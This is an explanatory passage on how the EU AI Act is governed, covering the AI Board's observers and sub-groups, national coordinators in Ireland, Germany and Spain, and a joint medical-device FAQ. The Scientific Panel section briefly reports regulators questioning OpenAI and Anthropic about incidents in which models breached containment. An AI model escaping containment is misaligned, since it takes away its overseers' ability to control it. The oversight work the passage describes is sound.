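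The AI Office can admit other countries if the Commission and the Board agree and their involvement is in the EU's interest. Ukraine asked in March 2025 to be admitted and attended its first meeting that October, according to its Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Ukraine joins the European AI Board* (2025). Its delegation presented the country's AI plans and asked for help in setting up regulatory institutions and an AI sandbox. The chair announced Moldova's observer status at the Board's eighth meeting, in June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda*. Both countries are candidates for EU membership and would have to apply the AI Act if they joined. By attending meetings, their officials can learn how other countries enforce it before they have to.

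Until the Board adopts the agenda, members can ask the chair to exclude observers from an agenda item or a whole meeting. Excluded observers receive minutes with those items removed. Admitting observers is easier because members can still discuss a sensitive case in private.

#### The European Parliament's request

A request from the European Parliament to observe the AI Board has proved more difficult. Kroet (2024) reported in October that the Parliament's committees on the internal market and on civil liberties were forming a group to monitor how the AI Act was put into practice, and that the legal affairs committee wanted to join it. The secretariats of the first two committees later made the request, and in March 2025 the Board's members discussed it and decided to analyse it further. At the same meeting they agreed by consensus to let the European Forum for Innovation Facilitators, a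 network of financial supervisors, observe the working group on sandboxes.

The Commission's late-2026 description of the Board named the Data Protection Supervisor and the three single-market countries as observers, but not the Parliament. The description also left out Ukraine and Moldova, so it may be incomplete, and it does not show whether the Parliament's staff ever gained access.

The case for admitting parliamentary staff as observers is that the Parliament helped write the law and has a duty to check how the Commission applies it. The Commission's AI Office runs the Board's secretariat, and the Parliament gets published minutes only after the discussion is over. The main argument against is that national officials may speak less openly about weak enforcement at home when a politician's staff are listening. The confidentiality rules might also make the seat less useful, because they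 cover observers and could prevent staff from telling the politicians they work for much of what they heard.

The European Parliament designates two members of the management board of the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), an EU agency, according to the ECDC's *Rules of Procedure* (2026). But that board governs an agency with its own staff and budget. The AI Board has neither, which weakens the case for giving Parliament full membership, but does much less to weaken the case for an observer's seat.

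### The Advisory Forum and the Scientific Panel

The AI Act places companies, campaigners and academics in two separate bodies, which advise but have no seats on the Board.

The Advisory Forum represents organisations with an interest in the law. The European Commission selected its 174 members from more than 700 applicants in industry, civil society and academia. According to the Commission, members serve two-year terms, renewable once, and give opinions when the Board or the Commission asks for them. The five permanent members are the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), its cybersecurity agency and three European standards organisations (FRA, 2026).

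In November 2026 the Forum elected two co-chairs, one for its commercial members and one for its non-commercial members. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* lists their employers as Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company, and the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, which works on fundamental rights. Having two co-chairs allows for disagreement among members. The Forum is too large to negotiate a text easily in full session, and at its second meeting members discussed AI companions and AI agents in smaller groups.

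The Scientific Panel is closer to the engineer in the earlier example. The Commission appointed its experts in June 2026 in a personal capacity, so they speak for neither a government nor an employer. They issue alerts about general-purpose models and advise the Commission and, on request, market surveillance authorities about them. The panel has already contributed to enforcement by supplying questions, after a special meeting in October 2026, for the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which the companies lost control of models. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to report every case in which a model breached containment, whether it affected the EU, and what they changed as a result.

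The advantage of keeping these experts off the Board is that companies regulated by the AI Act do not help decide the advice their regulators receive. The Board's rules also require outsiders who attend its meetings, unless they represent a public authority, to first declare any interests that might affect their independence. The drawback is that voting members receive much of their technical knowledge second-hand. If the panel's experts think a test is useless, they can tell the AI Office, but they cannot vote against a Board document that recommends it.

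### Finance ministries and central banks in one committee

The EU's Economic and Financial Committee is the closest precedent for combining institutions with different mandates. It began work on 1 January 1999 and prepares decisions that national ministers make in the Council, including whether a country's budget deficit is excessive. Its members come from finance ministries, which follow their ministers' instructions, and from central banks, which the EU treaties forbid to take instructions from governments.

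Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 21 December 1998 on the detailed provisions* (1998), each country appoints two members, a senior official from the ministry and another from the national central bank. The European Commission and the European Central Bank (ECB) appoint two members each. All members must be experts with outstanding competence in economics and finance. This is realistic because many senior officials in the field are economists, but governments would probably find it harder to find senior officials with comparable expertise in AI.

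The final text explicitly gives each institution one of the two seats. The ECB had asked for explicit wording on this in its opinion on the draft. Without it, a government could perhaps have filled both seats from its ministry.

#### When central bankers attend

Two seats per country made the committee large. It had 34 members when the EU had 15 member states, and the ten countries due to join in May 2004 would raise that to 54. When it revised the committee's statutes, the Council of the European Union (2003) accepted that central bankers' participation would have to change, but considered it important to keep their expertise and involve them in matters they were responsible for.

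The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 26 April 2012 on a revision of the Statutes* (2012), which sets out the statutes now in force, provides for two kinds of meeting. The full committee has 58 members, given 27 member states. The smaller one excludes the members from the national central banks and has 31, including two from the ECB. The full committee, which includes the national central bankers, regularly reviews the list of topics on which it expects them to attend, so they have a say in which discussions they miss.

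#### Who votes

The committee votes only if someone requests it, and each member normally has one vote. But when the committee advises on a matter that the Council may later decide, central bankers and the Commission can take a full part in the discussion but cannot vote. This leaves one vote for each country's ministry, the same number as on the AI Board. The committee must also report minority and dissenting views, so ministers can learn that central bankers disagreed even though they could not vote.

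The statutes do not give a reason for the exception, but it suits both central bankers, who avoid sharing responsibility for a political decision, and ministers, who receive advice that their own officials have approved. The rule dates from the committee's first statutes. The European Commission loses its vote under the rule but considered the draft of those statutes appropriate overall.

However, no equivalent rule stops ministry officials from voting on advice about the central banks' responsibilities. An AI committee that copied the statutes would keep regulators out of votes on future legislation but still let ministries vote on how inspectors should handle cases, which is the greater worry for an independent AI regulator.

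#### How the committee chooses its president

Members elect a president by majority for a renewable two-year term. Central bankers can vote but cannot stand. The first statutes, in the copy published by the archive CVCE (2006), reserved the post for officials from national administrations. The 2012 revision made the president of the Eurogroup Working Group, which prepares meetings of the euro countries' finance ministers, eligible too. Euro leaders had decided to make that job full-time, so its holder would leave national service and become an EU employee. Thomas Wieser, the committee's president, explained in a letter to the Council that the change allowed one person to hold both posts.

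A president who comes from a national ministry must pass their country's vote to an alternate. The country keeps its vote, and the president can run the meeting without arguing for a national position.

The statutes also require committee members to be guided by the general interests of the Union, whereas each representative on the AI Board votes on behalf of a member state. A finance official will no doubt still defend the national position, but the statutes give that official a reason to depart from it.

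### A ministry and a regulator that disagree

Who sits on the committee matters most when two institutions from the same country disagree. Suppose the AI Board is preparing an opinion on whether the ban on emotion recognition at work covers the panic-detecting software. Latvia's market surveillance authority, which knows about the monthly worker scores, wants such software treated as banned. A Latvian ministry fears accidents at chemical plants and wants a broad safety exception.

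| Design | Latvia's votes | What other countries hear |
|---|---|---|
| One seat per country | One, which the institution in the seat casts | One position, unless the member brings the other institution and lets it speak |
| Two seats per country | Two, which cancel out | Both positions |
| Seats by function | One in a committee of regulators and one in a committee of ministries | The authority's position in one committee and the ministry's in the other |

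If Latvia has one seat and the ministry holds it, Latvia votes for the broad exception, and the other countries may never hear about the monthly scores. The authority could still restrict the software, and other governments would then see Latvia enforce a different reading of the law from the one it supported in Brussels. If the authority holds the seat, Latvia's vote matches its enforcement, but the authority cannot promise anything that needs the ministry's money or a change in the law. A single seat works well only if the two institutions settle their differences before the meeting.

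When both institutions have seats, the other members hear both sides of the disagreement. They learn about the scores and the accident risk, and can see that Latvian inspectors are unlikely to follow an opinion with a broad exception. The drawback is that a country whose institutions disagree has no effect on the result, while one whose institutions agree has two votes. Under the Economic and Financial Committee's rules, who votes would depend on the question. Both institutions would vote on how to read the existing ban, because that opinion is not advice for a later Council decision. Only the ministry would vote on whether to change the ban, and the committee would report the authority's objection.

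Another problem with applying the central bank model to AI is that a country has one central bank but may have several AI regulators. Latvia would have to choose one for the second seat, and might pick the one responsible for banks over the one responsible for workplaces. A rotating seat would help. When the AI Office set up a working group on how the AI Act fits with other EU laws, it let countries name several substitutes, who could take turns depending on the topic.

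Allocating seats by function gives the authority the most freedom. It would meet only other market surveillance authorities and could show them its evidence in detail. But the disagreement would then reappear between the two committees. The regulators' committee might recommend treating the software as banned while the ministries' committee adopted the broad exception, and the company could cite whichever document suited it. This design therefore needs a rule about which committee prevails on which questions.

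Each member state has a single voting seat on the AI Board, but some other seats are assigned by function. The Board's standing group of market surveillance authorities admits only those authorities and the Commission, as the AI Office reminded governments in its 2025 *MS nominations for Phase III AI Board Subgroups*. The group reports to the Board, but the rules of procedure also let it adopt recommendations independently when it acts under the EU's general law on market surveillance. The Latvian authority could use that route to defend its reading of the ban even if the ministry held Latvia's seat on the Board.

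This combination suits AI better than a second seat for every country, because it can include several regulators without doubling the size of the Board. Its weakness is that in Board discussions, a regulator's evidence may still have to pass through the ministry. In March 2025 the members agreed that anyone who wanted a position recorded in the minutes had to ask for it during the meeting. That does little for a regulator who attends as a national expert and disagrees with the member from the same country. The Board could adopt the Economic and Financial Committee's duty to report dissenting views and extend it to national experts. This would probably not require changing the AI Act, since the Board's members can amend its rules of procedure by a two-thirds majority.

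## How one country's authorities reach a single position

Where several authorities share AI oversight, someone has to collect their views before an AI Board meeting and, if they disagree, decide which view the country presents. For example, a country's representative may promise that inspectors at home will treat panic-detecting software as banned. That promise is unreliable if the workplace safety regulator has never seen the case file, or if the data protection regulator interprets the ban differently.

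### What the AI Act requires at home

The AI Act addresses this in two places, using confusingly similar terms. Article 70(2) provides for a "single point of contact" in each country. Kroet reported that only seven countries had named one by September 2025. Article 65(4) makes the country's representative the "single contact point" for the Board. This representative is an official who may not work for the institution named as the single point of contact.

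Neither article explains much about how authorities should reach a single position. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* points out that the AI Act mentions single points of contact only briefly and does not define their tasks. A government can use its contact point only to receive correspondence, or build a coordinating agency around it. Neither article specifies whose view prevails if two authorities still disagree after meeting, and the representative cannot decide for them.

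A minister can settle disagreements within a ministry but not between independent regulators. A government therefore needs the regulators to agree on a position beforehand, and Ireland has set up a public body largely for that purpose.

### Ireland's sectoral regulators

*Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (Lynch and Davis, 2026), a briefing for the Irish parliament, describes Ireland's system as a "distributed model", in which existing regulators supervise AI in their own sectors and a central authority coordinates them. The government approved the model in March and July 2025, according to Mondaq's *Irish Government Publishes General Scheme Of AI Bill* (2026). Regulations made that July designated the authorities.

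Ireland designated fifteen bodies to enforce the AI Act, according to Irish Legal News' *Ireland designates AI Act enforcement bodies*. They include the Central Bank, the Data Protection Commission, the Health and Safety Authority, the railway regulator, the Marine Survey Office and the Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, who also served as the first single point of contact.

These Irish authorities hold the enforcement powers. Their officers can enter premises, take product samples under a cover identity and seize unsafe products. They can impose fines through three procedures, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq (2026). Under the general procedure, an independent adjudicator decides the case, and the fine takes effect only once the High Court confirms it. The Central Bank uses its existing procedure, and the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission has a new one.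 Two regulators that agree a product is illegal could therefore take different amounts of time to penalise its maker.

Suppose a chemical plant in Ireland installs the panic-detecting software. The Health and Safety Authority would want to know whether the software prevents accidents. The Data Protection Commission would be more interested in the voice recordings and the monthly score for each worker. Ireland cannot offer the AI Board a dependable position until the two regulators have compared what they know.

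### What the AI Office of Ireland can do

The AI Office of Ireland, or Oifig IS na hÉireann, came into being on 31 July 2026, two days before national authorities began enforcing the AI Act. It is separate from the European Commission's AI Office, so "the Irish Office" is used here for clarity. Section 9 of the Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026), the Irish parliament's law, lists its main functions:

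- coordinate the authorities' activities to encourage consistent implementation and supervision of the AI Act
- help the authorities cooperate and share information, and support their joint investigations and enforcement
- promote AI innovation and literacy
- make the public more aware of AI and of people's rights and obligations under the AI Act
- help the authorities obtain technical, legal and regulatory expertise
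- advise the Minister on request.

The Minister can add related functions by order, and either house of parliament can annul the order.

None of the functions on this list lets the Irish Office instruct a regulator or reverse its decision. The commentary on Mondaq calls the Office's leverage "coordinative, advisory, and reputational", which is closer to the law than the account in Institute of Directors Ireland's *AI Round-Up* (2026). The *AI Round-Up* overstates the Office's position under section 9 by calling it the country's effective "AI regulator" and describing the sectoral authorities as reporting directly to it.

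The Irish Office's firmer powers concern information. An authority that lets a company skip the usual conformity assessment in an exceptional case must inform the Office, according to the Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026 Explanatory Memorandum* (2026). The Office must also keep a national register of banned AI practices, serious incidents involving high-risk systems, and high-risk systems in critical infrastructure. Because the register has entries from every sector, the Office could notice that two regulators had dealt with the same product.

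The register has a gap similar to the one in the EU's dispute procedure. If the Health and Safety Authority decides that the panic detector falls under the safety exception, it has no banned practice to record. The Irish Office would then learn about the decision only if the Authority mentioned it or someone complained.

Complaints may help fill that gap. According to another law firm's commentary on Mondaq (2026), people can complain either to a market surveillance authority or to the Irish Office, which makes an initial assessment and can pass the complaint on. A plant worker who does not know which regulator is responsible can therefore write to the Irish Office.

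The Irish Office may gain more influence by supplying expertise than from any formal power. A railway regulator will struggle to hire its own machine-learning engineers, and if it borrows them through the Irish Office, it will probably hear how other regulators have approached similar systems. The Irish Office has less to offer financially. The government's outline of the law, published in February 2026, included a levy on regulated companies to fund the authorities, but the bill did not. The Minister told the upper house that the authorities would rely on their existing budgets, which the Irish Office does not control.

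### The board and the Minister

A seven-member board governs the Irish Office. The Minister appoints the members, normally from candidates recommended by the state's recruitment service, although that requirement did not apply to the first board. The board must meet at least once every three months, with at least five members present. It decides by majority, and the chair has a casting vote.

The first chair is Mary Doyle, a former senior civil servant, according to The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body*. The other members are an official from the Minister's own department, an accountant, two professors, and managers from the media company Shutterstock and the fund services group Carne. None of them represents a sectoral regulator on the board. The board oversees the coordinator, and the authorities have to reach their common position elsewhere.

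The law partly protects the Irish Office's coordinating work from the Minister. The Minister can direct the Office in writing to comply with government policy on AI, and must lay a copy of the direction before parliament. This power does not cover the Office's work in coordinating the authorities, supporting their cooperation or giving them access to expertise, and the Minister cannot use it to interfere with fines. For example, a Minister who wanted a broad safety exception for panic detectors could not order the Office to steer the regulators towards one.

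The role of single point of contact is in a different section of the law and is not on the list of protected functions. Read literally, the law lets the Minister direct which government policies the Irish Office follows when it deals with the Commission, but not when it coordinates regulators at home. The distinction may be deliberate, since governments usually want to control what their country says abroad. It could still put the Irish Office in an awkward position if the Office had just helped the regulators agree on a narrow exception.

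The Minister also influences the Irish Office in less direct ways. The Office needs the Minister's approval to appoint staff and depends on the Minister for its funding. The Minister can remove a board member if this is necessary for the board to oversee the Office effectively, but must first give reasons and consider the board's views.

### The cooperation forum

The authorities' common meeting place is a cooperation forum, which the Irish law covers in one sentence. Section 45 requires the Irish Office to set it up so that authorities can cooperate, coordinate and exchange information. The explanatory memorandum says the Office "may" establish the forum, but the law says "shall". Section 45 does not name a chair, set a voting rule or oblige anyone to attend.

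The forum could produce an Irish position on the panic detector as follows:

1. The AI Board circulates a draft opinion on emotion recognition at work, and the Irish Office sends it to the authorities concerned.
2. At the forum, the Health and Safety Authority presents accident records and the Data Protection Commission presents the monthly worker scores.
3. The Irish Office finds an engineer to check whether the alarm works without storing scores. It does, so the Irish Office drafts a compromise: the safety exception covers live alerts but not scoring.
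4. If both regulators accept the text, Ireland's representative presents it to the Board. If one refuses, the Irish Office can report the disagreement but cannot resolve it.

The law does not prescribe this sequence, though every step fits the Irish Office's functions.

The authorities can make a more durable arrangement by signing cooperation agreements. These can divide responsibilities and set out how the authorities share information and enforce the law together. They must notify ministers and publish the agreements. An agreement could, for example, make the Health and Safety Authority responsible for workplace alarms, with a duty to consult the Data Protection Commission about voice data. The Irish Office can suggest such an agreement, but the regulators have to sign it.

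### The missing market surveillance role

The government's February outline made the Irish Office both a market surveillance authority and the single point of contact, though it would have had no sector of its own to supervise. The explanatory notes treated the Office's market surveillance status as a technical step, since Article 70(2) requires the single point of contact to be a market surveillance authority.

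The bill published in June kept the Irish Office's contact role but dropped its other designation. The commentary on Mondaq warned that Ireland would not comply with Article 70(2) unless the Office received that designation. It described the change as following from the distributed model, in which regulators supervise the sectors they know.

A simpler explanation is that the government may have meant to designate the Irish Office in the same way as the other authorities, through regulations that a minister can amend. The Minister said this while the bill was before parliament and promised a designation by 2 August 2026. Parliament then passed the bill without amendment, and the President signed it on 21 July. After the Irish Office's launch, lawyers writing on Mondaq (2026) still expected the designating instrument "in the coming weeks".

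An instrument followed, but it is unclear whether it solved the problem. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) adds "further bodies" to the list of market surveillance authorities, but the department's summary does not name them. The Irish Office may be one of them. However, the government had already agreed to designate five other authorities by amending the same regulations, so the summary would also fit an instrument that covered only those five. Later descriptions of the Irish Office as a coordinator do not show whether it was designated, because a market surveillance authority without a sector would do much the same work as a coordinator.

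Without the designation, the Irish Office would have no claim to a place in the AI Board's standing group of market surveillance authorities and would depend on a sectoral regulator to report back. The Commission could also take Ireland to court for breaching Article 70(2), though it would have little reason to hurry if the contact point answered its letters.

### The United Kingdom, Germany and Spain

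Other countries have given their coordinators either less law to rely on or more cases of their own.

The United Kingdom's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum has no statutory basis. The competition, data protection and communications regulators founded it in July 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined the following year. The forum cannot require its members to do anything, so they can decline to join a project. They can share confidential files only where the laws governing them permit it.

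Voluntary cooperation has still produced common positions. In 2021 the competition and data protection regulators issued a joint statement on how their fields interact. In 2024 the forum opened a pilot advice service for companies whose questions about AI or digital products concerned more than one member. The regulators gave each company one joint, informal answer, which did not bind them in later cases.

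A House of Lords committee recommended in 2021 that the forum become a statutory body and that regulators have duties to cooperate. A duty would help most when a regulator has little to gain from attending. It would not by itself bring in regulators other than the forum's four members, such as the Health and Safety Executive, which investigates accidents at British chemical plants.

Germany has chosen a coordinator that also enforces the law. The implementing bill that its cabinet approved in February 2026 makes the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy networks, the main market surveillance authority and the single point of contact. The bill places a coordination and competence centre inside the agency to supply other authorities with expertise and encourage them to interpret the AI Act in the same way. Financial supervisors and product safety authorities continue to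 oversee their own fields, and many of the product safety authorities belong to the federal states.

The German agency can decide cases in its own field without anyone's agreement, which gives its interpretation weight, but the centre has no general power to instruct the other authorities. The agency also has a stake in how the authorities divide the work. Germany's data protection authorities objected to an earlier draft because it gave the agency supervision of AI in policing, which they argued the AI Act reserved for them. The Irish Office does not compete with regulators for cases, so they may find it easier to trust as a neutral host, but it also lacks experience in deciding cases.

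Spain created a dedicated AI supervision agency, AESIA, by royal decree in August 2023. It belongs to the ministry responsible for digital policy. An agency has fewer positions to negotiate when it handles more of the cases itself, but even Spain has not given AESIA all of them. The government's draft law of March 2025 left AI in banking, insurance and securities to the financial supervisors and gave some biometric systems to the data protection agency. The panic detector infers emotions from voices, so it might fall to the data protection agency instead of AESIA.

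The AI Act makes it difficult to give one agency all AI oversight. It normally assigns AI in regulated products to the authorities that already supervise those products, and banks' high-risk AI to financial supervisors. A dedicated agency reduces disagreements but still needs a way to deal with those that remain.

| Coordinator | What it can require | What it can only ask for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office of Ireland | Notice when an authority exempts a system from conformity assessment | A common reading of the law, joint investigations, a shared position |
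| German coordination centre | Nothing in general from other authorities; the agency that houses it decides its own cases | A common reading by financial, product safety and state authorities |
| Spain's AESIA | Compliance from companies in its own field | Agreement from authorities responsible for other fields |
| UK forum | Nothing | Members' staff, information and support for joint positions |

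### What the 2026 readiness study measures

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assesses how prepared 24 countries are for the risks of advanced AI, using 22 indicators across six areas and public information up to 31 August 2026. The study was written for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Most of the countries are relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, the area closest to coordination among agencies. They are weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% have relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

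The study's main findings do not include a separate score for coordination among agencies, and its editors warn against reading the assessment as a ranking, so it cannot show whether Ireland's design works better than Germany's. Its method also favours coordination that appears in public records. A cooperation forum established by law is easy to find there, but two regulators who settle a disagreement over a panic detector in an afternoon usually leave no public record of it. The weak result on incident reporting is more useful to a coordinator, because regulators cannot agree on how to treat incidents they have never heard about.

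## Standing and temporary working groups

Once a country's authorities have agreed on a position, someone has to turn it into wording that the other countries can accept. The AI Board has little time to do this in its own meetings. Its third meeting, in March 2025, ran from 10.00 to 16.45 and had six substantive items, according to the European Commission's minutes. If each of the 27 representatives spoke for two minutes on every item, that alone would take almost five and a half hours. Senior members may also lack the technical knowledge to draft the wording.

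The Board leaves much of the detailed drafting to sub-groups. Each country can send an official who knows the subject, and a sub-group can spend a whole afternoon on one definition. The specialists have usually settled most of the disagreements before the senior members see the text.

### How a sub-group begins and ends

The rules of the European Artificial Intelligence Board set out the main steps:

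1. The AI Office consults the Board's chair and proposes terms of reference, which define the group's tasks, membership and way of working. Board members can also suggest a new group.
2. The Board adopts the terms of reference.
3. Governments appoint members and send the AI Office their names and affiliations. They can choose their Board representative or anyone else with relevant expertise.
4. The group, which the AI Office chairs, works on its drafts. It can invite other authorities and experts to particular meetings, but must tell the Board whom it invited and why.
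5. The group reports to the Board on the issues in its terms of reference.
6. A temporary group dissolves as soon as it has fulfilled its mandate.

In practice, setting up sub-groups and starting their work have overlapped. The European Commission reported that in December 2024 the Board adopted the terms of reference for its first sub-groups and heard updates from them at the same meeting. The second batch of sub-groups discussed their own draft terms before the Board adopted them all in March 2025. Specialists are well placed to judge which tasks are realistic, but a group that helps write its own mandate may make it too broad.

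It can be hard to tell when a temporary group has finished. The sub-group that reviewed the Board's rules of procedure had one task with a natural end, but the sub-group on medical devices produced a set of answers that it intends to keep updating, so it could continue as long as the law keeps changing.

### The three phases and the nomination letters

At its first meeting, in September 2024, the Board planned to set up its sub-groups in phases. The Phase I and Phase II groups, which included one on general-purpose models and one on regulatory sandboxes, were all meeting regularly by March 2025. Phase III, in the second half of 2025, consisted of the two standing groups that the AI Act requires. They probably came last because member states had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would sit on them. The Board also created groups outside this plan as needed, such as one on transparency.

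For each group, the AI Office writes to the member states' ambassadors to the EU and asks them for nominations. *Member States’ nominations for ‘Phase III’ AI Board sub-groups* (European Commission, 2025) covers the two standing groups. Sioli (2025) made a similar request in *Member States’ nominations AI Board sub-group on transparency* for the group that would follow the code of practice and guidelines on AI-generated content and other transparency duties.

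| Sub-group | Rank and institution | Expertise | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authorities | "One technical-level representative" from the single point of contact, and a substitute | Not specified | 15 September 2025 |
| Notifying authorities | "One technical-level representative and one substitute" from the notifying authority | Not specified | 15 September 2025 |
| Transparency | One technical-level representative and one substitute from "relevant Member States' ministries" | "One or, preferably, multiple areas covered by Article 50" | 15 October 2025 |

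The letters do not define "technical-level". In EU administration, a technical-level official is usually someone who handles a subject day to day, and may be a lawyer rather than an engineer. All three groups asked for members of the same rank, so they differ mainly in their members' mandate.

The choice of ministries for the transparency group is surprising, because national authorities enforce many of the rules it covers. A ministry official can comment on a draft code but may never have handled a complaint about an unlabelled deepfake. The choice may have been practical, since many countries had no designated authority at the time.

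The timetable was also tight. Sioli signed the letter on 3 October 2025, which left governments 12 days to nominate someone before the first meeting on 23 October. Article 50 covers chatbots, the marking of AI-generated content, emotion recognition and deepfakes, and few officials are likely to know several of these subjects well. A government with a large digital ministry could probably find a suitable person in that time, but one with a small ministry might have to send whoever was available.

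### The two standing groups

The standing groups give market surveillance authorities and notifying authorities a place to cooperate and exchange information, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 149 Establishment of Regulation Board*.

#### Notifying authorities

The group of notifying authorities discusses the bodies that certify high-risk AI systems. A certificate from a body approved in one country is valid throughout the EU, so a careless approval in Latvia can put an unsafe product on sale in Italy. In March 2025, several Board members asked the Commission for guidance on applying the rules on these bodies.

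*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, is likely to increase the group's work. Certification bodies already approved under certain product laws can assess high-risk AI in those products for now, if they meet some conditions, but they must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Where the product law allows it, a body can send one application for both approvals, and the authorities responsible for the two laws must cooperate in assessing it. Many applications could arrive shortly before the deadline, so the authorities would do well to agree beforehand on what counts as sufficient knowledge of AI.

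#### Market surveillance authorities

The group of market surveillance authorities is unusual in being both a sub-group of the Board and the AI Act's administrative cooperation group (ADCO). The EU's general law on market surveillance provides for a committee of this kind for each area of product law.

This is why only market surveillance authorities and the Commission can attend, although the Board may invite representatives of the Advisory Forum to its other sub-groups as observers, according to the European Commission's text of Article 65. Inspectors have good reason to meet without outsiders. If the Latvian authority tells its colleagues about a planned unannounced inspection of the company that makes the panic detector, a leak could ruin it.

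The Board's rules are less strict on this point and let its permanent observers attend all sub-groups. The European Data Protection Supervisor can reasonably count as a market surveillance authority, but the rules do not explain how the status of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway fits with the restriction on ADCO meetings.

The restriction also leaves out many national regulators. Under the letter, each country's representative comes from its single point of contact, so a financial supervisor or workplace regulator has no seat of its own even if it is a market surveillance authority. Such a regulator can brief the contact point beforehand, or the group can invite it when a case concerns its sector. The AI Office advised countries without designated authorities to nominate someone provisionally from the institution they expected to designate.

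As an ADCO, the market surveillance group can also adopt its own recommendations, whereas other sub-groups prepare texts for the Board. It could, for example, recommend that inspectors always check what data managers receive from a panic detector before accepting it as safety equipment. The Italian authority would not have to follow the recommendation, but its inspectors would know to look for the monthly worker scores. The authorities could agree on the recommendation without waiting for the next Board meeting or ministry approval.

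### What older ADCOs do in a year

Roughly thirty ADCOs cover other EU product laws, such as those on toys, lifts, machinery and radio equipment. They typically meet about twice a year. Members compare difficult cases, agree on how to interpret technical requirements and plan joint projects. The groups' tasks under the general market surveillance law also include developing common inspection methods and suggesting shared approaches to problems that several authorities face.

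Joint testing campaigns are the most tangible result. The members choose a type of product that has caused problems in several countries and agree on a test plan. Inspectors buy samples in shops and online, and laboratories test them using the same method. The group compares the results, and each authority then orders corrections or recalls under its own powers.

In 2014, for example, the ADCO for electromagnetic compatibility, which deals with equipment that can disturb radio signals, ran a campaign on solar panel inverters. Most of the inverters tested exceeded the limits on interference. Because the results came from several countries, they made it clear that the problem lay with the product type, whereas one country testing a few inverters could have dismissed the failures as bad luck. However, countries choose whether to take part, and the campaign could not make every authority act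 on its results.

The EU Product Compliance Network, which began work in 2021, connects the ADCOs. It brings together the Commission, the ADCO chairs and representatives of each country's single liaison office, which coordinates market surveillance in that country. The Network adopts a work programme, sets priorities that concern several kinds of product, and organises joint tests, training and staff exchanges. Its decisions are non-binding recommendations. It could help with a talking toy that uses AI, for instance, because separate authorities may be responsible for the toy's materials, radio link and software.

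A joint campaign would be harder to run for AI systems than for inverters, which are the same in Riga and Rome and don't change from month to month. The panic detector may run on the company's servers and change between the Latvian test and the Italian one. It may also work better in one language than in another. The authorities would have to specify the software version, the test date and the voice recordings, and it might be simplest for one authority to run the test while the others observed.

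The AI Act allows authorities to investigate together when a category of high-risk systems presents a serious risk in at least two countries. The AI Office coordinates these investigations. Most rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 or later, so the first joint campaigns are more likely to concern banned practices or the labelling of AI-generated content.

### The joint paper on medical devices

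One sub-group's work can be followed from its mandate to a published text. Many companies that sell medical software have to comply with both the AI Act and the EU's two medical device regulations, one on devices in general and one on laboratory tests such as blood tests. The AI Board covers the AI Act, and the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of national experts chaired by the Commission, covers the device regulations. If each had issued its own guidance, manufacturers could have received different answers to the same question.

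The Board's rules allow its sub-groups to meet with other expert groups and produce joint documents. The AI Office decides on such meetings after consulting the chairs. According to the European Commission, the Board's sub-group on medical devices and the MDCG's group on new technologies jointly wrote a list of frequently asked questions. Both parent committees endorsed it. The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) announced the publication on 19 June 2025.

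The Board did not meet between 24 March and 30 June 2025, and the March minutes record no decision on the paper. Board members therefore probably endorsed the paper in a written vote.

#### What the paper answers

Suppose the company in the invented case makes a second version of its software for psychiatric clinics, which alerts a nurse when a patient's voice suggests a panic attack. Under the device rules, this version falls into class IIa, the second lowest of the four main risk classes. The answers in the table come from MDCG (2025).

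| Question | Answer in the joint paper | Result for the clinic software |
|---|---|---|
| When is medical AI high-risk under the AI Act? | When it is a medical device or a safety component, and the device rules require a notified body to assess it | High-risk, because class IIa devices need that assessment |
| Does high-risk status raise the device's medical risk class? | No | It stays in class IIa |
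| Does the manufacturer need separate files for each law? | No, one set of technical documentation covers both | The company adds the AI Act's requirements to its existing file |
| Which procedure applies if the AI Act also lists the use as high-risk? | The one for regulated products | The company follows the device procedure, although emotion recognition is also on the list |
| Do the AI Act's bans depend on the device's class? | No | The clinic cannot rely on the device's certificate if it uses the software to monitor its nurses |

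These answers also help authorities. The Latvian and Italian device regulators can now start from the same text when the manufacturer asks whether its software is high-risk. A notified body can also use it to plan an assessment. For instance, the MDCG paper confirms that the device rules on sampling still apply, so for some classes of device the body can examine the files of representative devices rather than those of every device.

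The paper leaves some of the harder questions, including details on training data and bias, to future Commission guidelines and technical standards. Guidance on software that changes after sale within preset limits is also still to come, and according to the paper it is expected to build on work by an international forum of device regulators. Waiting is probably sensible, because an early answer that contradicted the later standards would have been worse than no answer. But manufacturers still lack detailed answers on some AI-specific points.

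The paper also states that it is not binding, that it does not represent the Commission's official position, and that any guidelines the Commission adopts take precedence. A Latvian inspector could depart from the paper without breaking a rule, although the inspector's government has a seat on both committees that endorsed it.

#### How the law changed afterwards

A year later, the Digital Omnibus confirmed one of the joint paper's answers. Under the amended Article 43, a provider whose product falls under both of the AI Act's high-risk categories must follow the procedure in the relevant product law, as the paper had advised. This does not prove that the paper influenced lawmakers, but companies that followed its advice will not have to change procedures.

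Other parts of the paper need revision. It places the rules on using sensitive personal data to detect bias in Article 10, but the Omnibus moved them to a new Article 4a. The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which affects the first question in the table. The paper's basic assumption that the two sets of rules apply side by side may become less accurate, because by 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where product laws already protect people well enough that some of the AI Act's requirements can be limited.

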